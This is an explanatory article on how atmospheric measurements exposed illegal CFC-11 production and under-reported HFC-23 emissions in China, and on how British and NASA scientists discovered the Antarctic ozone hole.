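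The interviews are good evidence that the practice existed and was not rare. People have little reason to confess falsely to using a banned chemical, and EIA later had a laboratory test foam samples from companies it had investigated. *Tip of the Iceberg*, EIA's follow-up for a meeting of the treaty's members, reports that the tests confirmed CFC-11. But 18 out of 21 can't be taken as the share of the industry that used the gas, because the investigators chose companies they could find online and most of those they questioned had no independent test. EIA's emissions estimate assumes the whole industry behaved like these few firms, so its rough agreement with the atmospheric figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

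Reporters in Xingfu, a town in Shandong, reached similar conclusions. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* describes an interview with Zhang Wenbo, the owner of a refrigerator factory, who said he had chosen CFC-11 because it was cheaper. During the interview, four officials walked in, handed him a leaflet warning against using the gas, and ordered his factory to close. Zhang said nobody had told him until the previous year that the gas harmed the atmosphere.

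The newspaper also described two environmental measures that might have increased demand for CFC-11. China had required better insulation in buildings, which meant more foam, and had restricted supplies of HCFC-141b, the main legal blowing agent, which also damages ozone but less than CFC-11 does. Shao Changying, an environmental official in Shandong, had written that the rising price of HCFC-141b encouraged some foam makers to return to black-market CFC-11.

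Chinese officials had known of illegal production for years. A provincial report from 2016 described it as "quite vigorous", and Shandong said in 2015 that it had shut 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical since 2013. One plant had made about 1,100 tonnes in less than a year before it closed in 2012, and its waste killed fish at nearby farms. That plant operated during the period that both *Nature* papers used as their baseline, so the baseline already included some illegal production.

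Nobody had connected these local cases with the slow decline of CFC-11 in the global atmosphere. The officials knew about individual factories but not their combined effect, and the atmospheric scientists could estimate total emissions without knowing where any of the factories were.

### China disputes the scale and enforces the ban

The Chinese government accepted that illegal production existed but disputed its extent. At a press conference after the 2019 paper, Liu Youbin, a spokesman for the environment ministry, said earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam. Yao Bo, a government atmospheric scientist, told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be wrong by nearly 50%. His figure is close to the team's own uncertainty, which was 3 Gg on an increase of 7 Gg. But as Rigby replied, the error could go in either direction.

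Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University who advises on the treaty, asked who could be buying so much of the gas. The answer depends on how much of the CFC-11 that manufacturers use escapes into the air. If only a tenth escapes, emissions of 7 Gg a year imply annual use of 70 Gg, which is more than China's production quota of about 60 Gg for the legal alternative. If 25–45% escapes, as Chipperfield and colleagues estimated, the same emissions require only 16–28 Gg of new CFC-11 a year, which would still be a large illegal trade but smaller than the legal market. About 15 to 25 plants as productive as the one that closed in 2012 could have supplied that amount.

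The ministry meanwhile sent out inspectors. Reuters' *China to crack down on illegal ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reported national inspections of the foam industry in August, the month after EIA published its findings. In a letter quoted in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London said officials had checked 19 foam companies. They had found CFC-11 at one, had found none at 12, and were still investigating the other six. They had also discovered two businesses making CFC-11 and CFC-12.

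China gave more detail in the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which UNEP circulated to the treaty's members. In July 2018, officials dismantled a workshop behind a seafood processor in Liaoning province, where they found 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. At an idle machinery plant in Henan, they found another 32.6 tonnes and 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11. In May 2019, they destroyed a second site in Henan that held about 70 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 13 tonnes of CFC-11.

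Between August and October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 businesses, tested products from 394 of them and eventually fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. EIA's 18 admissions out of 21 is a much higher rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable because inspectors visited foam companies and their suppliers across every province, while EIA looked for companies that openly advertised.

The inspections also had weaknesses. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, EIA believed the inspections missed the main problem because the producers were unregistered businesses. Caixin reported that staff at a Hebei factory had told EIA they received warnings of inspections and hid their materials. The campaign also started after months of news coverage. In mid-2019, officials visited 656 companies in the 11 provinces where they thought the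 problem was most likely, tested products from 322, and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for a second test. These referrals suggest that some illegal use continued or that foam containing CFC-11 was still in stock, although the portable detectors may have given false positives.

The most promising measure targeted carbon tetrachloride, which illegal producers cannot easily do without. Only 16 companies in China produced it as a by-product of making other chemicals, so officials could monitor them far more easily than thousands of foam makers. From June 2019, the ministry stationed inspectors at these plants in two-week shifts, including holidays, and required the companies to install equipment that continuously recorded their output of carbon tetrachloride. Makers of another refrigerant set up a hotline and offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production.

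### Emissions fall

By 2019 the rise in emissions had reversed. Montzka and colleagues used measurements from both global networks to calculate that worldwide emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 Gg. NOAA (2021) described this as a return to pre-2012 levels. The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 sped up from about 0.3% a year in 2017–2018 to about 0.7% a year afterwards.

The measurements from Gosan and Hateruma showed a matching fall. Eastern China emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019, 10 ± 3 Gg a year less than in 2014–2017. The updated analysis revised the figure for 2008–2012 slightly, to 7.2 ± 1.5 Gg a year, so emissions in 2019 were at or below the level before the rise. The two stations were about as sensitive to emissions from the region in 2019 as in earlier years, so a change in wind patterns is unlikely to explain the fall.

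Montzka linked the faster decline in CFC-11 to his team's warning. "We raised a red flag," he told Inside Climate News for *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. The order of events at first seems to support him. His paper appeared in May 2018, the press and EIA named the foam industry within two months, nationwide inspections began in August, and atmospheric CFC-11 started to decline faster between late 2018 and early 2019.

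Emissions of two related gases, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, fell in eastern China one to two years before those of CFC-11. This complicates the account because it suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. Some enforcement also came before the paper. Zhang remembered officials first warning him about the gas in 2017, and The New York Times reported that the government tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018. Montzka had presented the irregular decline of CFC-11 at two scientific meetings in 2016, but nothing indicates that those talks influenced Chinese policy.

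Seizures alone cannot explain the fall. The three raids in China's report removed about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, enough to make at most about 220 tonnes more CFC-11. Together that is one or two percent of the 16–28 Gg producers would have needed to make each year. If enforcement caused the decline, it must have worked mainly by closing plants and deterring the remaining producers and their customers. The permanent inspections at the carbon tetrachloride plants started too late to explain a change already visible in early 2019, though they may have helped prevent a revival.

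Market evidence is limited. One person in the industry told Caixin in 2019 that the crackdown had raised the price of CFC-11 but that the price had since fallen. A lasting shortage should have kept it high, so the fall could mean that producers had resumed work or that foam makers had become too afraid to buy. The 2019 measurements fit the second explanation better.

Publication therefore probably accelerated a decline that had already begun and made it harder for local officials to ignore the remaining producers. The scientists who measured the fall wrote that a substantial delay to ozone recovery had been avoided "perhaps" because of timely reporting and the response in China. Nobody can say how quickly production would have stopped without the 2018 paper, since earlier local crackdowns had closed individual plants without preventing others from opening.

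### The gas that remains in foam

Dialogue Earth reports that the Montreal Protocol's technical panel had concluded in 2018 that new, unreported production was the most likely source, but had not named anyone responsible. Total illegal production is harder to determine. By 2019, worldwide emissions above the 2008–2012 average had totaled 70 Gg. If that was the 25–45% of production that escapes early, illegal producers had made roughly 155–280 Gg by then, and more if the illegal production already in the baseline is counted.

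Analysis of the two stations' records suggests that eastern China's bank was up to 112 Gg larger in 2019 than before 2013, probably because of the new production. If all of that eventually escaped, it would delay the recovery of ozone by about four months globally and five to nine months over Antarctica, at the rates Chipperfield and colleagues calculated, in addition to the delay from gas already emitted. The emissions measured in 2019 give some reason to think that the new bank is smaller than the upper limit or leaks slowly. At a leak rate of 3.5% a year, 112 Gg would release almost 4 Gg annually, leaving only about 1 Gg of the region's 5 Gg of emissions to come from all the older foam.

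Some of the CFC-11 may have left China. Foam makers often buy polyols, a main ingredient of polyurethane, with the blowing agent already mixed in, and China exports large quantities of these blends. EIA suspected that some of them contained CFC-11. Its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* listed these exports and hidden stockpiles among the questions the 2019 paper had left open.

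Exports could help explain the part of the global increase that nobody located. Global emissions fell by about 18 Gg and eastern China's by about 10 Gg, so roughly 8 Gg of the fall happened elsewhere, similar to the 4–10 Gg a year of the rise that had no known location. The comparison is rough because the two falls cover different periods and have large uncertainties, but the unlocated emissions seem to have risen and fallen at about the same time as the Chinese ones. Foam makers abroad who depended on Chinese supplies would produce that pattern, and so would factories in parts of China that the two stations cannot monitor.

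## HFC-23: when the air contradicts official reports

CFC-11 emissions fell back within about a year of the paper that exposed them. A gap of similar size between reported emissions and those estimated from air measurements opened for another gas, HFC-23, in 2015 and had not closed by 2024, the latest year with an estimate. China and India had reported that their factories were destroying almost all the HFC-23 they produced, but AGAGE's measurements showed global emissions reaching a record.

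HFC-23, or trifluoromethane, is a very strong greenhouse gas, though it does not destroy ozone. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) puts its warming effect over 100 years at 12,690 times that of the same mass of carbon dioxide, and its atmospheric lifetime at about 228 years. Most HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon and similar plastics. The process replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in chloroform with fluorine, but in some molecules it also replaces the third, which produces HFC-23. Factories can vent this gas, use it to make other chemicals or incinerate it.

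### What China and India reported

Reported and measured HFC-23 emissions used to agree. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet climate targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones, and from 2006 factories there earned credits for destroying HFC-23. Critics suspected some factories of making extra HFC-23 to earn more credits, but the factories did destroy the gas, and global emissions fell from 13.3 Gg in 2006 to 9.6 Gg in 2009. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, found that measured and expected emissions differed by an average of only 0.7 Gg a year from 1995 to 2014.

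The credits had stopped by the end of 2014, and emissions that year were back at 14.5 Gg. China then reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India had let its producers vent the gas after their credit projects ended, but in October 2016 it ordered them to incinerate it. These two countries made 75% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, so global emissions should have dropped steeply.

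To estimate how steeply HFC-23 emissions should have fallen, Stanley and colleagues multiplied developing countries' reported HCFC-22 production by typical by-product rates and added the emissions that developed countries reported. They then subtracted the destruction that China and India reported, which was 6.1 Gg in 2015, 13.4 Gg in 2016 and 17.1 Gg in 2017. That left expected global emissions of 2.4 Gg in 2017.

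### What the stations measured

The team calculated actual emissions from the records of five AGAGE stations, using the twelve-box model. HFC-23 suits this method because so little of it breaks down. One ppt of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12.6 Gg. In 2018 the level averaged 31.1 ppt and was rising by 1.1 ppt a year, so the atmosphere gained about 13.9 Gg. Given the model's lifetime of 240 years, another 1.6 Gg broke down. Emissions were therefore roughly 15.5 Gg, close to the team's estimate of 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg, the highest on record. A 20% error in the lifetime would change this result by less than 0.5 Gg. If factories had emitted only 2.4 Gg, the level would have almost stopped rising.

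In 2017, measured HFC-23 emissions were about six times the expected figure, exceeding it by 12.5 ± 0.7 Gg. The excess over 2015–2017 totalled 24.4 Gg, which has the same warming effect as about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly Spain's total greenhouse gas emissions in 2017.

The expected figure is less certain than the measured one. For 2014, the same accounting gave 20.8 Gg, 6.3 Gg more than the team measured, probably because some factories kept their incinerators running after the payments stopped. That error made expected emissions too high, but from 2015 they were far too low.

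### Where the gas came from

Park and colleagues (2022) and Adam and colleagues (2024) used the Gosan record to estimate regional emissions, much as others had done for CFC-11. According to Montzka and colleagues, who summarise both studies, eastern China's emissions rose between 2015 and 2019, when China reported its steepest cuts. They peaked at 8.0 Gg in 2019, fell to 4.6 Gg in 2021 and were 5.6 Gg in 2023. Measurements from a station in Guangzhou gave an imprecise estimate of 6.7 ± 3.1 Gg a year for 2021–2022, consistent with the Gosan results.

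The estimates for 2023 show smaller mismatches elsewhere:

| Region | Estimated from the air (Gg) | Officially reported (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 0.9 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 0.23 ± 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Western Japan | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.01 or less (all of Japan) |
| North-western Europe | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.02 (for 2022) |
| Australia | 0.025 | 0.055 |

Under-reporting is therefore not unique to China, but eastern China accounts for about 40% of the global gap, while the other regions together account for only 2–4%.

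The regional estimates add up to 6.1 Gg, which leaves about 8 Gg of the 14.2 Gg emitted worldwide in 2023 without a known location. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no recent estimates from atmospheric measurements, but they generated only 1.7 Gg, or about 7% of the HFC-23 that governments reported as a by-product that year. The Montreal Protocol's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) puts all known sources outside the reported by-product emissions at 0.5–2.5 Gg a year. Even if those five countries vented all their by-product HFC-23 and the other sources were at the top of that range, 3 or 4 Gg would remain, give or take 1 Gg. The remainder could come from the parts of China that Gosan cannot observe, an obvious candidate because China generated 79% of the reported total, or from factories missing from the official reports.

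### Did factories destroy less than they reported?

If plants were releasing HFC-23 that they reported destroying, the gap between measured and reported emissions should have opened when reported destruction jumped, and emissions should have kept following HCFC-22 production. Both happened. According to Montzka and colleagues, the gap grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 Gg within five years, while reported destruction in a few developing countries rose by more than 15 Gg. Global emissions fell by only about 1.6 Gg between 2014 and 2016, although China's reports alone implied a fall of 13 Gg. Stanley and colleagues noted that HCFC-22 production fell by 6.3% over the same two years, and that emissions rose again when production did in 2017.

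The destruction equipment works. Under the credit scheme, factories destroyed almost 10 Gg of HFC-23 a year in 2010 and 2011, and the atmospheric measurements matched. Rust and colleagues (2024) tested a single Dutch factory by releasing a tracer gas beside it at a known rate and measuring both gases downwind. The wind dilutes them about equally, so if the air contains half as much HFC-23 as tracer, by mass, the plant is emitting HFC-23 at half the tracer's release rate. They concluded that factories can cut their emissions sharply if they run the equipment properly. One well-run plant is little evidence of how others operate, but together with the results of the credit scheme, it makes it unlikely that the technology failed.

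Idle or bypassed incinerators are more likely, partly because of cost. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* cites Chinese government figures of $5–9 per kilogram destroyed. At that price, destroying the 15.2 Gg that China's reports implied for 2017 would have cost $76–137 million. That is cheap for the climate benefit, at 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, but a factory earns nothing from destroying the gas without credits or subsidies.

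Factories did destroy some of the gas. Stanley and colleagues inferred that developing countries kept about 4.7 Gg out of the air in 2017, compared with the 17.1 Gg that China and India reported. By 2023, global emissions were about half of what they would have been if HCFC-22 plants had released all their HFC-23.

Some of the misreporting may be innocent. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel describes a plant that tests its main vent four times a year, but happens to test only when the gas is going to the incinerator. Its operator could report zero emissions while following the rules. Other operators may record any level too low to detect as zero, or never check for HFC-23 slowly escaping from the tanks of hydrochloric acid that the process also produces.

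If a plant vents its HFC-23 10% of the time and tests at four random moments, all four tests will miss the venting about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If it vents half the time, as the global figures would suggest for an average plant, all four will miss it only one time in sixteen. Random sampling could therefore hide small lapses at many plants, but probably not a gap this large. Sampling done mostly while the incinerator is running could hide much more.

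### Could the gas have another source?

Unreported HCFC-22 production would also create HFC-23, and an illegal plant would have little reason to incinerate it. Inside Climate News reports a few cases of illegal production in China, where limits on HCFC-22 as a refrigerant may be creating a black market. But HCFC-22 plants generate HFC-23 equal to only 1–4% of their output, so the 2017 gap would have required roughly 310–1,250 Gg of secret HCFC-22, compared with reported world production of 947 Gg. (Stanley and colleagues give the required amount as 4,250% of reported production, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.) By comparison, the illegal CFC-11 trade probably needed 16–28 Gg a year.

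Secret production on that scale would also have had to begin rather suddenly around 2015. If manufacturers sold the HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, much of it would eventually leak and show up in the networks' HCFC-22 record. That record would be a weaker check if they turned the HCFC-22 into plastics on site.

Other sources also contribute. Making the building blocks of Teflon from HCFC-22 releases perhaps 0.1–1 Gg of HFC-23 a year, and chip factories, fire extinguishers and very cold freezers each release around 0.1 Gg. Some newer refrigerants form HFC-23 as they break down in the air, adding less than about 0.2 Gg. To explain the gap, one of these sources would have to be several times larger than anyone has estimated and to have grown quickly after 2014. The Montreal Protocol Technology and Economic Assessment Panel found no source that had.

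Hu Jianxin, the Peking University professor who questioned the scale of the CFC-11 trade, told Inside Climate News that many small sources could still add up to a large one. Ben Adam, who led the 2024 study, thought Teflon production was probably the most important of these small sources, but far less important than HCFC-22 production.

The evidence therefore points mainly to incomplete destruction at HCFC-22 plants, many of them in China, with perhaps a gigagram or two from other processes. This is still an inference. Montzka and colleagues say the measurements do not yet show why emissions continue, and they do not rule out inaccurate reports or unknown sources.

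### The position in 2026

In September 2026 the Montreal Protocol Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reported that global HFC-23 emissions had stayed at about 14 Gg a year from 2022 to 2024. Reported emissions and estimates for all other known sources came to 1.5–3.5 Gg, which left around 10 Gg that the panel could not explain. For 2024, China reported 0.94 Gg from 23 plants and India reported zero.

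By 2023, HFC-23 emissions had fallen 16% from their 2018–2019 peak, with eastern China accounting for most of the fall. The cause is uncertain, but more factories may have begun using their incinerators properly. Eastern China's decline came mostly in 2020 and 2021, largely before a treaty required China to destroy the gas, and then stalled.

That obligation comes from the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol. The amendment requires countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", from 2020 or from when they ratify it, whichever is later. China ratified in 2021. The emissions that Stanley and colleagues measured contradicted official reports but did not breach the obligation, because they occurred before it took effect.

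The treaty's members have so far responded mainly by requesting information. At their 2024 meeting, the United States and Canada called on countries with large discrepancies to reduce them, while China's delegate said that more research and technical capacity were needed, according to Inside Climate News. Members agreed to share data voluntarily. In November 2025, they asked both expert panels for another update and invited countries to examine their emissions "as appropriate", according to the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

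In December 2025, China's environment ministry issued a technical specification for how HCFC-22 plants must calculate and report their HFC-23 emissions. It took effect on 1 March 2026, and no published estimate of global emissions covers the period since then. If factories report more of what they release, the gap between reported emissions and those estimated from air measurements could narrow without any fall in emissions.

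### Why this gap has lasted longer than the CFC-11 one

Any new production of CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so Chinese officials could close a workshop as soon as they found it. HFC-23 comes from legal factories that make a product the world still uses, and the treaty does not say how much HFC-23 they must destroy. Megumi Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told Inside Climate News that if a country reported destroying some HFC-23 at each facility, her office would take that to mean the country had destroyed it to the extent practicable. A plant could meet that standard while venting most of its HFC-23. EIA's US branch argues that "practicable" should mean technically feasible. The United States limits HFC-23 emissions to 0.1% of a plant's intended output.

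Seki also said that her office takes reported destruction at face value and that no country was under investigation for non-compliance. As with CFC-11, atmospheric measurements cannot show which plants are responsible. Campaigners investigating CFC-11 could question foam makers and test products, but they cannot do this for HFC-23 because plants release it through a vent.

Only about two dozen plants in China make HCFC-22, compared with thousands of foam makers, so there are few possible sources to check. But someone has to measure each plant's emissions, from inside or close downwind, and China has less to gain from allowing this than it did from pursuing illegal workshops. Its government could blame the CFC-11 on unregistered businesses. If HCFC-22 plants are the source of the HFC-23, the fault lies with registered factories and with figures that China submitted.

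## The Antarctic ozone hole and the satellite data that were set aside

The scientists who tracked CFC-11 and HFC-23 trusted their instruments enough to contradict official reports, but two groups measuring ozone over Antarctica in the early 1980s got readings so low that they first suspected their instruments. One group, at the British Antarctic Survey, announced the ozone hole when it published its results in May 1985. The hole is a severe thinning of the ozone layer that returns every southern spring. The other group, at NASA, had satellite measurements of the same loss. The popular story that NASA missed the hole because its software threw the low values away is mostly wrong, though it describes a real problem.

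### A record begun for other reasons

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, set up a station at Halley Bay in Antarctica in 1956 for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of measurements of the Earth. Ozone was one of many measurements, and it interested mainly meteorologists studying how air moves in the stratosphere. Chemists did not suggest that CFCs might destroy ozone until 1974. By then the British Antarctic Survey was running the station and had continued the measurements.

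Halley's staff used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures ozone by the ultraviolet sunlight it absorbs. The instrument picks out two wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The more ozone there is overhead, the dimmer the first becomes relative to the second. The operator turns a dial that dims the brighter beam until the two match, and the dial's position gives their ratio. Leaving out the scattering of light by air and haze, the calculation is

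X = (L₀ − L) / (μ × Δα)

X is the total ozone overhead, L is the logarithm of the ratio at the ground, and L₀ is the same logarithm above the atmosphere. Δα is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths. μ is the length of the light's slanting path through the ozone layer divided by the length of a vertical path. The result is in Dobson units (DU), and 300 DU is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at ground-level pressure.

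The operator can find L₀ from the ground by taking readings through a day when ozone is steady. As the sun climbs, L changes linearly with μ. Extending that line to μ = 0, where there would be no atmosphere in the way, gives L₀. An error in L₀ would shift every ozone figure calculated from it. Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, found inconsistencies between the L₀ values for different instruments and recalculated the record back to 1957.

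Halley's first spring readings had looked wrong. Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, expected ozone at Halley to follow the same seasonal pattern as at Spitsbergen in the Arctic, six months apart, but the values for September and October 1956 were about 150 DU lower than he expected. In an account that the British Antarctic Survey reproduces, he recalled suspecting the observer or the instrument until the same thing happened a year later. The polar vortex, a ring of winds that isolates the air over the pole in winter, lasts longer into spring in the south and keeps ozone low. The 1956 readings were about 300 DU, which remained normal for October at Halley until the mid-1970s, so they don't support the claim, made by some people, that the ozone hole existed before CFCs could have caused it.

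October ozone fell by around 3% a year from 1976. In 1983 it dropped below 200 DU for the first time, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. By 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, an article from UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. The October value for 1996 was 149 DU.

### How the British group convinced itself

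The decline went unnoticed for several years partly because the survey was far behind with its data. Full records came home by ship, usually more than a year after the observations. When Jonathan Shanklin joined in 1977, about ten years of readings still had to be entered into a computer. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Jon Shanklin* (1999), he described typists who confused ones with sevens and observers who wrote down local time instead of universal time. He corrected an absurd value if one or two such slips explained it, but deleted the reading if it took three.

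Joseph Farman, who ran the programme, had looked for a long-term trend in the 1970s, but in the wrong season. He explained in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999) that he had examined January to March, when ozone is steadiest and a small trend would be easiest to see. October values vary widely depending on when the vortex breaks up. His choice made sense for detecting a small worldwide decline, but the actual loss was large and came in spring.

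In 1983 Shanklin pointed out that the October averages were falling. Farman wanted proof that the instrument had not drifted, which a graph of monthly averages did not provide. In November 1984 he and a colleague, Brian Gardiner, went back to the readings taken with the instrument pointed directly at the sun, which are the most reliable. They compared ozone before and after the polar night, the months when the sun stays below the horizon. The two had been much the same for about 20 years, but now ozone was far lower when the sun returned.

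They also checked the records of routine tests with standard lamps, which would have revealed a seasonal fault in the instrument. The lamps had changed far too little to explain the drop. Ozone did not fall similarly at other times of year, which is strong evidence against a wrong L₀. In the formula, an error in L₀ changes the ozone figure by an amount that depends only on μ. According to the British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data*, μ at midday is 2.5 in mid-October and 2.6 on 1 March. A wrong L₀ would therefore have lowered the March figures by almost as much as the October ones.

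Two more checks came from work done for other reasons. The survey had replaced Halley's instrument in the summer of 1981–82 as part of routine maintenance, and Shanklin had run the old and new ones side by side for two weeks and found that they agreed. The survey's other station, Faraday, also recorded a decline, though a weaker one, as Farman expected of a site near the edge of the vortex.

The group submitted its paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve 1984. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported unusually low ozone at Syowa, on another part of the Antarctic coast, from observations made in 1982. His results appeared in conference proceedings and a polar institute's journal, and drew little notice. They covered a single year, so they could not establish a decline. The vortex also covers Syowa only some of the time, which makes a low reading there harder to interpret. Farman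 had a long record that he had already checked, so he could say with confidence that nothing similar had happened in its first 18 years.

### Why nobody expected the loss there

Chemists had predicted that CFCs would thin the ozone layer slowly, with the first effects about 40 km up, where there is little ozone to lose. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) put the expected fall in total ozone at about 1% a decade, averaged over the globe. At Halley that would have been 3 DU a decade, within the 1–2% uncertainty of a Dobson instrument. The actual loss was about 100 DU in less than a decade, most of it around 20 km up.

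The forecasts came from models of a single column of air at 30° north. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin complained in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that people often accepted such results as global estimates by default. The models also left out reactions on solid surfaces, which chemists knew could release chlorine from CFCs out of the compounds that usually keep it from attacking ozone. Tony Cox, who led the chemistry chapter of the 1985 international ozone assessment, explained in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Tony Cox* (2009) that simple calculations had made these reactions seem negligible because the known particles were too few and too low in the atmosphere. The assessment contained a hint that polar regions might behave differently, but no forecast of anything like the hole.

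Farman and colleagues blamed chlorine mainly because the obvious alternative, a change in air circulation, was unlikely. Winds and temperatures in the lower stratosphere had not changed, while the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere had been rising. They proposed that the extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, through its effect on nitrogen oxides. ICI, a British CFC manufacturer that saw the paper before publication, objected that the part about CFCs was not good science. Farman told the American Institute of Physics that he had agreed but kept it in because he could find no other change to explain the ozone loss.

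ICI had a point, because almost any two quantities that change steadily over the same years will appear to be related. Farman later acknowledged that the chemistry his team had proposed could explain a loss of 10 or 15%, but not 30%. The British paper was therefore much stronger evidence of the loss than of its cause. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested a better mechanism. Clouds of frozen particles form in the very cold polar stratosphere, and the reactions that chemists had dismissed take place on the surfaces of those particles. According to RealClimate, an aircraft expedition in 1987 settled the case for chlorine.

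### What happened to NASA's satellite data

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried an instrument called TOMS that mapped total ozone over most of the globe every day by measuring ultraviolet sunlight scattered back to space. To convert these measurements into an amount of ozone, the software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Their totals ran from 200 to 650 DU, so a value far outside that range could not be reliable. The software flagged anything below 180 DU as a possible error.

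In the popular version, this check deleted the evidence, and NASA's scientists found the hole only when the British paper prompted them to re-examine their data. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990), the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story. He had read it in a German newspaper and heard it from colleagues, none of whom could supply any facts. NASA's Richard McPeters wrote to him that it began when a colleague who was not directly involved in processing the ozone data at the time gave a mistaken answer on a television programme.

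According to McPeters, the software never discarded data. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, some of which were bound to be wrong, and no reliable reading below 180 DU existed before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the number of flagged readings jumped. The team ruled out a satellite fault, then looked for ground measurements. The only Antarctic ones available came from the South Pole, where a Dobson instrument measured about 300 DU, while the satellite measured less than 180 DU.

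The South Pole readings were wrong because the operator had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody at NASA knew that. Halley's data could have settled the matter, but they were not in the international archive. Farman saw little point in sending raw figures he would later revise, though he admitted to the American Institute of Physics that laziness was also a reason. NASA had to wait until October 1984, when new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite data.

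Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 DU. His letter went to a centre in Virginia that flew ozone balloons but did not run the satellite instruments. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there passed it on to the satellite team in Maryland. A prompt reply would not have helped much, because the satellite team was about nine months behind and had not yet processed that month's data.

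Farman gave a harsher account in a British Library interview, which a reader quoted on RealClimate. He said the software had flagged about 70% of the data for one October and that nobody had been looking. Bhartia and McPeters, who were members of the team and have an interest in defending it, say they found the problem within hours. The best evidence is a conference abstract the team submitted in December 1984. It reported unusually low ozone in October 1983 and 1984, which would not have been possible if nobody had examined the flagged readings. Farman's group submitted its own paper the same month, and *Nature* published it in May 1985, before the conference in August.

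The October 1983 measurements took 22 months to reach an audience. About eight months passed before anyone processed them, and the team spent another six checking them and the last eight waiting for the conference. The 180 DU threshold therefore accounts for only part of the delay. In August 1986, Richard Stolarski and colleagues at NASA published the first full analysis of the satellite trend, using data reprocessed with extra low-ozone profiles. The analysis confirmed Halley's 1983 values and showed that the loss covered most of Antarctica.

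The flags also cannot explain why NASA saw no trend before 1983. October ozone over Antarctica was already falling, but not yet far enough to trigger the check, so the software accepted the data that contained the decline. Contamination had degraded the instruments within a year of launch, and an international panel had judged them unfit to detect the small changes that models predicted. NASA found a partial solution only around 1983. Until then, it had little reason to trust a trend in the record and, given the forecasts, no reason to look for a large one.

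### Filtering errors without losing surprises

A filter based on past measurements treats an unprecedented true value like an error, because both lie outside the previous range. Even if it removes only some of the readings, it can distort their average. Suppose four true readings are 150, 170, 190 and 210 DU, with an average of 180. A filter that drops readings below 180 leaves an average of 200. If every reading then falls by 20 DU, the true average falls to 160, but the filtered one falls only to 190. The filtered average can never go below 180, however much ozone is lost.

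Lowering the threshold would let more transmission errors into the record, and some readings are nonsense, such as the near-zero ozone values that Shanklin's calculations sometimes produced. A better approach is to count the flags as well as the readings. If random faults affect one reading in 10,000, an area that supplies 20,000 readings in a month should have about two flags. Thousands of flags in one region and season must have a common cause. In 1984, NASA's team noticed the jump in flags for this reason.

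A cluster of flags does not show whether the common cause is in the atmosphere or the instrument. Satellites have difficulty over Antarctica in spring because the sun is so low, which had already made one earlier case ambiguous. In *Discovering the ozone hole* (2015), Kleespies, a former NASA contractor, recalls mapping where software had failed to process data from an earlier satellite for 1970–71. One type of failure, for values below a limit he remembers as 200 DU, occurred mostly over Antarctica. In 1978 he showed the map to senior scientists, who discussed it for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies thinks he had found an early sign of ozone destruction. That is doubtful, because Halley's October averages were still normal in 1970–71, but an investigation might have prepared the team for 1983.

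Checking against an independent instrument can show which of the two explanations is correct, provided that instrument is accurate. In 1984 NASA had conflicting readings from one satellite and one ground station and could not tell which was wrong. A third set of measurements would have helped, and two already existed, at Halley and Syowa. RealClimate's Gavin Schmidt therefore sees the episode mainly as a failure of communication between isolated groups rather than a case of excessive trust in algorithms.

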